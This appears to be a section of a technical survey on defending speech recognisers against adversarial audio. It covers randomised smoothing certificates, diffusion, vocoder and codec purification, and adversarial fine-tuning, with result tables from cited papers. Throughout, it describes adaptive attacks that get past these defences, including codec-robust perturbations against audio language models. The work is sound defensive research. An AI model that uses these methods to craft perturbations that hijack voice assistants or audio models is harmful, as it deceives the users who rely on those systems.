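WER is only one way to sort the outputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to group answers about images, for instance by meaning or by whether they are harmful. Similarly, a voice assistant could certify which command it carries out instead of the exact words. Seferis and colleagues prove that if the grouping model's errors are symmetric, it can be wrong up to half the time without making the certified radius too large.

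### Ten seconds of speech

Take a ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second, with a typical (root-mean-square) level of 0.05. It has 160,000 samples, so its norm is $0.05 \times \sqrt{160{,}000} = 20$. Add noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ and suppose that 99.9% of the noisy transcripts are good. The certified radius is

$$R = 0.02 \times 3.09 \approx 0.062,$$

which corresponds to an SNR of $20\log_{10}(20/0.062) \approx 50$ dB. The untargeted attacks of the previous section did serious damage at 35 dB, with perturbations nearly six times as large.

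Even showing that $p$ is at least 0.999 takes a lot of computation. If $p$ were lower, the chance of $n$ good transcripts in a row would be below $0.999^n$, which falls to 0.1% at about 6,900 passes. A single bad transcript raises the number of passes needed to about 9,200. At the 2.5 seconds per recording that DeepSpeech needed in the WaveGuard tests, 6,900 passes would take nearly five hours. Olivier and Raj, who had one consumer graphics card, considered certification infeasible and reported no certified radii.

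The table shows the best possible result for this recording, where every noisy transcript is good. All rows are at 99.9% confidence.

| Passes | Share $p$ established | Certified radius | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.008 | 68 dB |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.030 | 56 dB |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.049 | 52 dB |
| 6,900 | 0.9990 | 0.062 | 50 dB |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.076 | 48 dB |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 0.087 | 47 dB |

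Seferis and colleagues argue that certificates lose little when they use a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples. The table partly supports them, since going from 100,000 passes to 1,000 weakens the certificate by less than 4 dB. But such a small difference also means that running more passes hardly helps. A perturbation at 35 dB has a norm of 0.36, so certifying it would require $\Phi^{-1}(p) \approx 17.8$. At most about one noisy transcript in $10^{70}$ could then be bad, and no test could establish a rate that low.

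More noise would increase the radius, but with $p = 0.999$, covering 35 dB takes $\sigma \approx 0.115$, more than twice the level of the speech. In tests by Żelasko and colleagues, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ already raised the WER to 70% or more without any attack.

A noise defence probably protects better than its proof guarantees. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) tested a classifier of spoken digits that uses a generative model to clean the audio. The classifier stayed 84% accurate under the PGD attack with perturbations of norm 0.253, while the certificates at norm 0.25 covered only 40% of recordings. But the certificates used much more noise than the PGD test, which lowered accuracy to 45% even at radius zero, so the looseness of the proof explains only part of the gap.

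Proofs that don't rely on random noise exist for small networks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) tracks the full range of possible inputs through the spectrogram calculation and the network. For a digit classifier with two recurrent layers of 32 units each, it verified 70% of the correctly classified recordings at a perturbation level of −80 dB. These proofs have no sampling error, but the perturbations are tiny and the network is much smaller than any current recogniser.

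### Longer recordings

The certified radius does not depend on the length of the recording, but the norm of the speech does. For a recording with $N$ samples,

$$\text{certified SNR} = \text{SNR of the added noise} + 10\log_{10} N - 20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In the example these terms are 8, 52 and 10 dB. With the same noise and $p$, each doubling of the length weakens the guarantee by 3 dB. One second of speech would be certified at 40 dB, and one minute at 58 dB.

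In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found the same effect when certifying classifiers of one-second spoken commands and five-second environmental sounds. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the median radius was 0.064 for both, which corresponds to 65.9 dB for the commands and 72.9 dB for the longer sounds. Both guarantees are weaker than in the example above because the clips were much louder (their level was 1, judging by the reported numbers), so the same noise was fainter relative to the signal.

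Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel, which offsets their larger number of pixels. This works because a larger image shows the same object in more detail. A longer recording usually contains more words, so it can't tolerate more noise per sample in the same way.

Length might still help indirectly. If the threshold $k$ is well above the recogniser's usual error rate, a longer transcript is less likely to exceed it by chance, just as 100 coin tosses are less likely than ten to give at least 70% heads. If errors are independent, $p$ could approach 1 fast enough to offset the extra length. But proving this would again require showing that failures are far too rare to find by sampling.

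The guarantee looks even weaker when the attacker has a limit on the change to each sample, as in PGD. If every sample changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.062 allows a change of only 0.00015, or about 5 on the 16-bit scale. For one minute of speech, it allows about 2. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the same decline occurs for a large class of other noise distributions.

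### What the guarantee leaves out

The reference sentence may be wrong. Olivier and Raj suggest using the voted transcript as the reference, because in normal use nobody knows what the speaker said. If the recogniser consistently transcribes "kitchen" as "chicken", the certificate only shows that a small perturbation won't change that transcript much. A defender who receives an already attacked recording computes the certificate around that recording, and so certifies the attacker's text if most of the noisy transcripts match it.

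The guarantee also applies to single noisy transcripts, and at the edge of the radius it promises only that more than half are good. Halfway to the edge, at about 56 dB in the example, at least 94% are good. Olivier and Raj state their final result as a guarantee about the transcript that the model predicts, but their proof doesn't cover the word-by-word vote. Suppose the reference is "open the door", the threshold is 50% and five passes give these transcripts:

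| | | | | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | close | the | door | 33% |
| Pass 2 | open | a | door | 33% |
| Pass 3 | open | the | window | 33% |
| Pass 4 | close | a | window | 100% |
| Pass 5 | close | a | window | 100% |
| Vote | close | a | window | 100% |

Three of the five transcripts are good, but the vote gets every word wrong.

Finally, the proof covers only additions with a small norm. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, makes the same point about smoothing in general. Even a harmless change, such as turning up the volume of the ten-second recording by 1%, can have a norm of 0.2, more than three times the certified radius. Cutting, stretching or delaying the recording usually changes it by far more.

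### Centre smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) offers a guarantee about the combined output itself. It works for any type of output that has a suitable distance measure. For transcripts, this could be the number of word edits needed to turn one into the other. WER is less suitable because it depends on which transcript is treated as the reference, though one could take the larger of the two values.

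The smoothed output $\bar f(x)$ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Suppose a ball of radius $r$ around $\bar f(x)$ still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation up to a given size. The smallest half-ball for the attacked input $x'$ then has a radius of at most $r$. Each ball holds at least half of the outputs and one holds more than half, so they share some output $y$. By the triangle inequality,

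$$d\big(\bar f(x), \bar f(x')\big) \le d\big(\bar f(x), y\big) + d\big(y, \bar f(x')\big) \le 2r.$$

The exact centre is hard to find, so the method takes the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound to $3r$. For speech, the result would be one of the recogniser's own transcripts, so it couldn't combine words from different passes as the vote does.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on images and face-detection boxes, but not on speech. Their default settings use 10,000 noisy samples to find the centre and a million to compute the certificate. With these settings, the method can't certify a radius of 0.062 in the ten-second example. It would have to prove that a ball contains nearly all outputs, and even a million samples leave too much uncertainty to do so.

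A radius of 0.04, or 54 dB, is possible, but the ball must then contain about 98.5% of the sampled transcripts. If the ball needs a radius of five word edits to do this, the guarantee allows the final transcript to change by up to 15 words, more than half of what people usually say in ten seconds. Olivier and Raj mention that centre smoothing might give tighter bounds for speech than their own method, but leave the question open.

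### A certificate for a talking assistant

Shamsaie and Modarressi obtain their certificate by adding noise inside the model. Their assistant first compresses incoming sound into a series of internal vectors. A certified version adds noise to these vectors 1,000 times, and a language model sorts each response into one of nine types. The certificate guarantees that the most common type stays the same, but the wording can change.

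The method adds stronger noise in directions where the vectors normally vary more, and it certified up to ten percentage points more decisions than uniform noise did. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 47.0% of decisions. With 1,000 draws and $\sigma = 0.25$, no certificate could exceed a radius of 0.616, even if every response had the same type.

These radii apply to the internal vectors, while an attacker changes the sound. Park and colleagues warn against treating the two as equivalent. In their tests on environmental sounds, adding noise to the spectrogram certified 68.4% of clips and adding it to the waveform certified 65.5%, but the higher figure does not directly measure robustness to changes in the waveform.

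Shamsaie and Modarressi convert their radius by estimating how strongly the encoder amplifies small changes. The estimate was at most 3.7 in 95% of the held-out segments. They call the conversion heuristic because this figure is measured and is not a proven upper limit. It suggests that the certificate covers perturbations about 26 dB below the masking threshold, or a twentieth of its amplitude. Their attacks ranged from 20 dB below the threshold up to the threshold, so the certificate covers none of them. The version they recommend using, which cut attack success to 8.3%, has no certificate, so the evidence for it is purely experimental.

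## Rebuilding the speech before recognition: vocoders, diffusion models and codecs

Randomised smoothing adds noise that stays in the recording, so the recogniser has to transcribe noisy speech. Purification instead uses a generative model to rebuild the speech before recognition. Because the model is trained only on clean recordings, its output should sound like natural speech whatever the input, and should leave out the perturbation, which does not sound like speech.

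The weakness of this idea is that the model must follow its input closely to preserve the words. Speech can sound natural and still contain the wrong words. If a perturbation makes "kitchen" a little more like "chicken", the model might output a clean recording of "chicken".

### A vocoder in front of the recogniser

A vocoder generates a waveform from a compact description of speech, often a mel spectrogram. The defence by Żelasko and colleagues computes the mel spectrogram of the incoming recording, discards the waveform and generates a new one with a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN. They trained the vocoder on 100,000 LibriSpeech recordings to match the original sound at several levels of detail and to produce speech that a second network, trained to tell generated speech from real speech, would classify as real. The procedure resembles WaveGuard's mel inversion, except that a neural network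 fills in the missing phase.

The table shows the vocoder's results against Qin and colleagues' masked attack, which raised the WER of both undefended recognisers to about 102%. All figures are percentages.

| Recogniser | Attack includes the vocoder | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | No | 14.1 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | No | 17.0 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
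| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | Yes | 17.5 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Transformer | No | 5.3 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
| Transformer, noise-trained | No | 5.2 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

The vocoder removed the attacker's text and restored many of the spoken words, which adding noise had not done. But when the attacker designed the attack to work through the vocoder, the ground-truth WER rose from 37% to 98%, about as bad as with no defence. Żelasko and colleagues tested this only on DeepSpeech 2, because the larger Transformer would have needed too much computation.

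The attacker's text still did not appear, and they conclude that the vocoder is useful even against an attacker who knows about it. But this was the same short attack as in their noise tests. The WaveGuard team's much longer attack got its target text through mel inversion, so more steps and a louder perturbation might well defeat the vocoder too. An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript needs neither. Seven steps of PGD through the vocoder, with no sample changing by more than 0.01, raised the WER to 77%, compared with 32% when the attack left the vocoder out.

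Żelasko and colleagues also tested the undefended Transformer on the recordings made to attack DeepSpeech 2. The target text no longer appeared in the transcripts, and the ground-truth WER was only 17.9%. These perturbations were much quieter than the ones made for the Transformer, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that almost any change to the system can stop a targeted attack that was not designed for that change.

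### AudioPure: adding noise and taking it out again

Diffusion models generate images or sound by removing noise in many small steps. AudioPure, which Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, uses only the last few of these steps. It first adds noise to the incoming recording $x$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\, z, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-\beta_i),$$

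where $z$ is Gaussian noise and the small numbers $\beta_i$ set how much noise each step adds. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then estimates the noise in $x_n$, and the system subtracts part of the estimate:

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}} \left( x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_n, n) \right) + \sigma_n z'.$$

The last term adds a little fresh noise, as is usual in diffusion models. After $n$ such steps, the result goes to the recogniser. The denoiser is DiffWave, an existing model for generating sound, and neither it nor the recogniser needs further training.

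AudioPure normally adds noise in three steps. With DiffWave's settings ($\beta_1 = 0.0001$, $\beta_2 = 0.0002$ and so on), this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024, similar to the 0.02 that Olivier and Raj used. The perturbation keeps 99.97% of its amplitude, but the noise masks it because the noise is about twelve times as strong as the largest change allowed in the main tests. The denoiser then estimates the audio before the noise was added, and since it learned from clean speech, its estimate should favour the speech over the perturbation.

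Wu and colleagues tested this on recordings of spoken digits, each about a second long. The attacker knew the defence and computed gradients through all of its steps. The table gives the percentage of digits that the classifier got right. PGD ran for 100 steps, with a limit either on the change to each sample (0.002) or on the norm of the whole perturbation (0.253). FAKEBOB is the black-box attack that Chen and colleagues also used.

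| Defence | No attack | PGD, limit per sample | PGD, limit on the norm | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Median filter | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

AudioPure did best under both versions of PGD, while adversarial training did better under FAKEBOB and on ordinary speech. A trained denoiser of the kind Joshi and colleagues use for speech recognition did much worse than AudioPure, with only 41% accuracy after 70 steps of PGD.

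This was a more careful test than most defences get. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps of PGD, and averaging the gradient over more noise draws made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change each sample by 0.05, so the attack works once the perturbation is loud enough.

The gradient may still have been inexact because, to save memory, Wu and colleagues recalculated the intermediate results when computing it instead of storing them, and the recalculated values are only approximate. With three steps, an attacker could probably store the exact values. *DiffHammer* (2024) describes a stronger attack on diffusion purification that works within 10 to 30 iterations, and questions how reliable such defences are. It also considers attackers who submit the same input repeatedly, which matters here because AudioPure draws new noise each time. Repeating the digit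 test with this attack would give better evidence of AudioPure's robustness than the 84% result.

The best number of steps depends on how loud the attack is. The next table shows accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

| Largest change per sample | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

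One diffusion step is enough against the quietest attack, and more steps only make the digits harder to recognise. But one step is useless against an attack eight times as loud. A defender has to choose the number of steps before knowing how loud the attack will be, and three is a reasonable compromise for these recordings.

The main limitation is that the classifier only picks one of ten labels, while a recogniser has to get every word of a sentence right from a vocabulary of thousands. Even if a recogniser had the same 84% accuracy on each word, with independent errors, only about 17% of ten-word sentences would be free of errors. AudioPure did worse on another set of recordings, with four keywords and clips of up to 1.9 seconds. Its accuracy was 91% without an attack and 61% under ten steps of PGD, although the test had only 100 recordings.

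### From single words to sentences

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the same purifier in front of DeepSpeech. They attacked 900 Common Voice sentences with Carlini and Wagner's method, using 300 sentences each of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–7 seconds. They measured character accuracy, which is 100% minus the character error rate. These are the results for the sentences of 3–4 seconds:

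| Diffusion steps | Accuracy, clean speech | Accuracy, attacked speech | Exact target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 21% | 91% |
| 1 | 76% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 61% | 44% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 46% | 0% |
| 5 | 51% | 46% | 0% |

With two steps, the attack never produced its exact target text at any of the three lengths. Kühne and colleagues describe this as a complete defence, but more than half of the characters in the transcripts of attacked speech were still wrong, as were a third of those in the transcripts of ordinary speech. After five steps, error rates were similar for attacked and clean recordings, mainly because the purifier had badly degraded the clean ones as well.

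One likely reason is that the purifier was not trained on sentences. Kühne and colleagues used the publicly released version of DiffWave without further training, and that version appears to have been trained on single spoken digits. The attack also did not take the purifier into account, so the zeros in the last column don't show how well the purifier would work against an adaptive attacker.

They also used the purifier to detect attacks by comparing transcripts before and after purification, as WaveGuard does. This caught 94–98% of attacks but also flagged 19–24% of ordinary recordings, which is far too many for a voice assistant.

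Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to sentences in *WavePurifier*. Their system treats the spectrogram as a picture, cuts it into squares and purifies each with a diffusion model made for images, which they trained further on clean speech. It then combines the purified spectrogram with the phase of the original recording and applies ordinary noise reduction.

WavePurifier uses different numbers of diffusion steps for different frequencies. More steps hide the perturbation better but also take the rebuilt speech further from the original, and the right balance may vary with frequency. Guo and colleagues searched for the best combination and chose 56 steps below 2 kHz and 40 above. These step counts can't be compared with AudioPure's three because the two diffusion models are different.

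Guo and colleagues attacked 100 sentences of about five seconds with each of three methods. After purification, the average character error rate was about 10% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 5% for the masked attack of Qin and colleagues, and 20% for SpecPatch, which adds a short burst of sound instead of changing the whole recording. Guo and colleagues counted a purification as successful if the character error rate was below 25%, and 98–100% succeeded. The threshold is generous, since the successfully purified SpecPatch recordings still had a word error rate of about 30%.

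This is much better than Kühne and colleagues' result against the same attack on DeepSpeech, probably partly because of the training on whole spectrograms of speech. But Guo and colleagues chose the numbers of steps by minimising the error on attacked recordings, apparently the same ones they report results for, so performance on new recordings could be somewhat worse.

Guo and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on WavePurifier. Computing gradients through its three diffusion processes needed more than the 11 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card, and they argue that an attack needing so much computing is impractical. This argument is unconvincing because they measured WavePurifier's speed on a server with eight 48-gigabyte cards. An attacker could rent a similar machine, or use the straight-through method, which needs no gradient through the diffusion model. They also cite AudioPure's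 good results against adaptive attacks, but those come from another model, on single words.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound with an encoder and rebuilds it with a decoder. Between the two, it stores the sound as a list of entries from fixed tables called codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough approximation $Q_1$ of the encoder's output $E(x)$, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on:

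$$z_q = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_k(E(x)).$$

Suppose one internal value is 7.3. A first codebook of multiples of 5 stores 5, which leaves 2.3, and a second codebook of whole numbers stores 2. The decoder receives 7. If a perturbation changes the value to 7.4, the decoder still receives 7, so the perturbation is removed. A third codebook of tenths would store the difference between 7.3 and 7.4, which would preserve the perturbation. Adding codebooks therefore preserves more of both the speech and the attack.

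Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, studied this balance with three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. They varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32 and ran untargeted, 100-step attacks on two recognisers, Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0, using LibriSpeech.

When the attack did not account for the codec, the WER was lowest with about four to eight codebooks, because using fewer damaged the words and using more let the perturbation through. The WER stayed low until the attack changed more than about 80–90% of the stored entries, then rose sharply.

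Prescott and colleagues' adaptive attack included the codec and used the straight-through gradient, averaged over eight slightly noisy copies. The table shows Whisper's WER when the attack could not change any sample by more than 0.01. EnCodec and DAC used six codebooks and Mimi used 32, which gives all three a similar bitrate.

| Processing before Whisper | Attack ignores the processing | Attack includes it |
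|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – |
| MP3 | 30% | 105% |
| Opus | 40% | 33% |
| EnCodec | 39% | 11% |
| DAC | 27% | 9% |
| Mimi | 32% | 11% |

For every method except MP3, the attack that included the defence did less damage than the one that ignored it. The first test covered 1,000 recordings and the second 500, but that doesn't explain a threefold difference for the neural codecs. The straight-through gradient must have been poor, as it was for the codecs in Chen and colleagues' speaker recognition tests, so the low figures don't show that the defences are robust.

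The first version of the paper, from March 2026, concluded that neural codecs kept their advantage under adaptive attacks. Prescott and colleagues had tried up to 500 steps and several amounts of averaging, and the WER changed by less than 2%. But the gradient pointed the wrong way, so more steps didn't help the attack, and the small change was not as reassuring as it would normally be.

In the revised version, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, they replaced the straight-through gradient with one that takes the codebooks into account. A codebook normally returns the single entry $c_j$ closest to the input $z$, a choice with no useful derivative. The usual way round this is a weighted average of all the entries,

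$$\tilde Q(z) = \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad w_j \propto e^{-\|z - c_j\|^2 / T},$$

where closer entries get more weight and a smaller $T$ brings the average nearer to the single closest entry. The average changes smoothly with $z$, so the attacker can see which way to push the input to reach a different entry.

With this type of attack, the WER was substantially higher for small and medium numbers of codebooks, even when no sample could change by more than 0.005. The advantage of a medium number largely disappeared. In many cases, adding codebooks now lowered the WER or made no difference, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. The balance between removing the perturbation and keeping the speech therefore depended partly on the attack, and a defender who chose six codebooks because of the first results would have gained little against a better attacker.

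An attacker can also put the perturbation where a codec will preserve it. Sadasivan and colleagues had not done this when EnCodec stopped their noise. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations in a codec's internal representation instead of the waveform, much as AudioShield does. These attacks on language models that accept audio succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. Waveform perturbations designed to withstand the same compression never succeeded more than 26% of the time.

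### Damage to ordinary speech and delay

Part of the damage to ordinary speech arises because the recogniser has not been trained on rebuilt audio. The vocoder and noise training together raised DeepSpeech 2's clean WER from 10.9% to 17.0%. When Żelasko and colleagues also trained the recogniser on vocoded speech, clean WER fell almost all the way back, to 11.3%, while the ground-truth WER under the masked attack rose slightly, from 37% to 42%. However, this extra training gives up one of purification's main attractions, which is that the recogniser can be left unchanged.

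The rest of the damage is harder to avoid, because the purifier has to treat every recording as if someone might have attacked it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between sound quality and robustness for systems that check a speaker's identity. A purifier could adjust its strength to each recording, as *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes for detecting faked voices, but attackers could then also target the component that sets the strength. The same paper warns that purification can help a recogniser while removing the traces that reveal a fake, so a service that needs both speech recognition and fake detection would have to keep the original recording for the fake detector.

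Diffusion also takes time, because each step needs another pass through a large network. On a fast consumer graphics card, AudioPure's three steps raised the processing time for a one-second clip from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds. In Kühne and colleagues' tests on a cheaper card, purifying a 3–4 second sentence took 0.9 seconds with one step and 2.7 seconds with five, in addition to the 1.3 seconds DeepSpeech needed.

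WavePurifier took 8.9 seconds to process five seconds of speech on a desktop computer with an older graphics card, about as long as DeepSpeech took to transcribe it. On the server with eight graphics cards, it took 0.58 seconds. Guo and colleagues suggest running WavePurifier on a server, since many voice assistants already send their recordings to one.

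## Adversarial fine-tuning of a recogniser and a denoiser

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training, whereas the purifiers in the previous section were trained on clean speech and first faced attacks in testing. An early study of adversarial training for speech made a recogniser better at handling everyday noise but did not test it against attacks. A later study did test its models against attacks, and the results depended heavily on how many steps the attack took.

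### Training on one-step attacks

*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) describes a recogniser meant to cope with background noise and unfamiliar microphones. In this hybrid system, a neural network estimates which of about 2,000 short speech sounds each moment contains, and a separate search uses a dictionary and a language model to turn the estimates into words.

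After training on each ordinary batch of speech, they used the single-step fast gradient sign method to make an attacked copy of the batch, then trained on that copy with the original labels.

The main test was Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise, a change of microphone, or both. The table shows WER in percent.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Both | Average |
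|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| One-step attacks | 3.51 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 9.49 |
| Teacher | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher and one-step attacks | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |
| Teacher and random changes | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |

The last three rows use a teacher, a network trained on clean recordings. The recogniser is given noisy versions of the same sentences and learns to match the teacher's outputs. The paper's headline result, a 23% relative cut in WER, came from using both the teacher and the attacks. The attacks alone gave a relative cut of 14%, and of between 5% and 6% on CHiME-4, a set of tablet recordings from buses, cafés and streets.

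In the last row, random changes of the same size replace the calculated ones, and most of the benefit disappears. So the gain came from pushing the features in the direction that most hurts the model's performance, not just from more varied data.

None of this measures resistance to an attacker. Café noise does not depend on the recogniser's parameters, so it hits a weak spot only by chance, whereas an attacker searches for one. A model can therefore become much more robust to noise without becoming more robust to attacks. Olivier and Raj found that Whisper handled white noise much better than a comparable model trained on less data, but did no better under untargeted PGD attacks.

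Sun and colleagues also perturbed the network's input features rather than the waveform. Each input covers 11 overlapping windows of sound, so the same moment appears in several inputs and can be changed differently in each. No real recording could produce these conflicting changes. An attacker who alters the waveform works under different constraints, so training on these inputs may not prepare a model for that attack.

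### When one step is enough

Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on one-step attacks can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces. When the limit on perturbation size was large, their one-step-trained models had no resistance to PGD. When the limit is small, the loss is often nearly linear around each input, so one step lands near the point that PGD would find, and one-step training can work.

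In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) observed the second case in speech. They trained recognisers on LibriSpeech in several ways and attacked them with a perturbation limit of 0.00004, which is about one unit on the 16-bit scale if it applies to the waveform. The table gives WER in percent.

| Training | No attack | One step | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8 | 48.7 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
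| One-step attacks | 33.7 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| PGD attacks | 33.2 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Feature scattering | 30.0 | 39.1 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| MixPGD | 29.0 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

One-step training did as well as PGD training here, even against 100-step attacks. Olivier and Raj wrote in 2021 that Sun and colleagues' method was "not nearly as robust as PGD training". That may well be true at the limits attackers normally use, but it is not true at the limit used here.

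Feature scattering generates its training attacks without the correct transcript, by pushing the model's output away from what it produces on clean speech. It performed exactly as well as PGD training under a one-step attack but nearly seven points worse under PGD-100, so testing with one step alone would have missed the difference. MixPGD, which Huq and colleagues propose, adds the two kinds of loss together and performed best throughout.

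Even the PGD-100 figure for feature scattering probably overstates the model's robustness. When Huq and colleagues computed perturbations on a different recogniser and transferred them, the model's WER reached 58.7%. Athalye and colleagues list a transferred attack doing more damage than a white-box attack as a warning sign, and it suggests that the white-box attack missed more damaging perturbations.

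### Three designs

Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) used much larger limits in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition System using Adversarial Fine-tuning*. Several of them had also worked on the vocoder defence. In that earlier paper, Żelasko and colleagues chose not to use adversarial training because it needs careful tuning and can fail against attacks not included in the training.

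The recogniser was a hybrid built on a Conformer, which combines the attention layers of a Transformer with convolutional layers. The tests used 100 LibriSpeech recordings, and the clean WER was 4.5%.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned trained models because adversarial training from scratch has trouble converging. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues had found that their smallest image classifiers, when trained on PGD attacks from the start, gave every picture the same label, although the same networks learned the task well from ordinary pictures. A recogniser already trained on speech is a better starting point. Olivier and Raj likewise found that starting from a trained model helped when they adapted DeepSpeech 2 to random noise.

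A denoiser is a network that takes in a noisy waveform and outputs a cleaner one. It has parameters $\phi$, and the recogniser has parameters $\theta$. The three designs differ in which networks they include and which parameters adversarial training may change:

- The tuned recogniser has no denoiser, and training changes only $\theta$.
- The joint design has both networks, and training changes $\theta$ and $\phi$.
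- The frozen design also has both, but training changes only $\phi$ and leaves the recogniser as it was.

When the recogniser is frozen, the gradient still passes through it to the denoiser. The denoiser therefore learns to produce audio that the recogniser transcribes correctly, whether or not the waveform closely matches the original.

For comparison, Joshi and colleagues also tested a denoiser without this fine-tuning, trained on a fixed collection of precomputed attacks. An attacker who takes the denoiser into account when computing an attack will find perturbations outside that collection.

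### Seven steps and five hundred

Joshi and colleagues used only PGD-7 attacks in training. They tested with PGD-7 and PGD-500, computing gradients through the whole defence. The table shows ground-truth WER in percent when the attack could change no sample by more than 0.01.

| Defence | PGD-7 | PGD-500 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser without fine-tuning | 41 | 94 | 53 |
| Tuned recogniser | 40 | 69 | 29 |
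| Joint design | 12 | 62 | 50 |
| Frozen design | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The denoiser without fine-tuning looks as good as the tuned recogniser against a seven-step attack, but it is nearly useless against a 500-step one. The joint and frozen designs are two points apart under PGD-7, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on 100 recordings, and 37 points apart under PGD-500, which is far too much to be chance. Someone choosing between them on the PGD-7 results might reasonably have picked the joint design, which makes more than twice as many errors as the frozen one under PGD-500.

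The defence did not get better as the attack got stronger, though the paper's summary figures can give that impression. Averaged over size limits and compared with no defence, the frozen design lowered ground-truth WER by 22 points under PGD-7 and by 45 under PGD-500. (The abstract prints "increase" for the first figure, evidently by mistake.) The gap widened because the undefended recogniser got so much worse.

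The frozen design was the most robust to targeted attacks. Under PGD-500 it raised target WER by an average of 68 points, so the transcripts mostly did not contain the attacker's sentence.

It is unclear why freezing the recogniser helped so much. Two adjustable networks may have more freedom to fit the peculiarities of seven-step attacks, while a denoiser that must work with an unchanged recogniser has to produce something close to ordinary speech. Alternatively, the chain of two networks may give the attack poor gradients, and 500 steps may still have been too few. The joint design chains the same two networks and did much worse, which counts against this second explanation, but fine-tuning can change how well gradients pass through a network.

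Work on denoisers alone gives some reason to test with more attack steps. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* attacked four recent denoisers, none of them trained to resist attacks, for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps each, or about an hour per recording. Perturbations 12 dB below the masking threshold could make all four output gibberish, even when the input speech was almost free of noise. One of them, Full-SubNet+, was partly protected because its gradients became extremely large, but attackers can usually get round this kind of protection. A denoiser that has not been trained against attacks on itself is therefore not a safe filter, and one that seems to resist them may only have gradients that are hard for an attacker to use.

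### What a seven-step attack can teach

In the tests by Żelasko and colleagues, each step was a fifth of the limit on perturbation size, so a sample could reach the limit in five of the attack's seven steps. But the attack computes its direction only seven times, and if the loss curves sharply, most of those directions are out of date by the end. An attack with 500 steps can keep correcting its direction.

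Attacks with few steps also tend to miss their target sentence. Żelasko and colleagues aimed their PGD attacks at random target sentences, and target WER stayed close to 100% throughout, though they expected more steps to lower it. A seven-step attack of this type therefore corrupts the transcript without producing the target sentence. Training on such attacks may give a model little exposure to the finely tuned perturbations that do produce it.

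Image classifiers seem to generalise better from training on short attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small colour photographs on seven-step PGD, and its accuracy fell only from 50.0% under that attack to 45.8% under a 20-step one. Other attack settings did not lower it much further. Part of the contrast with Joshi and colleagues arises because they tested with 500 steps rather than 20. But an attack on a recogniser may also need more steps because it has to change a whole sequence rather than the single answer a classifier gives.

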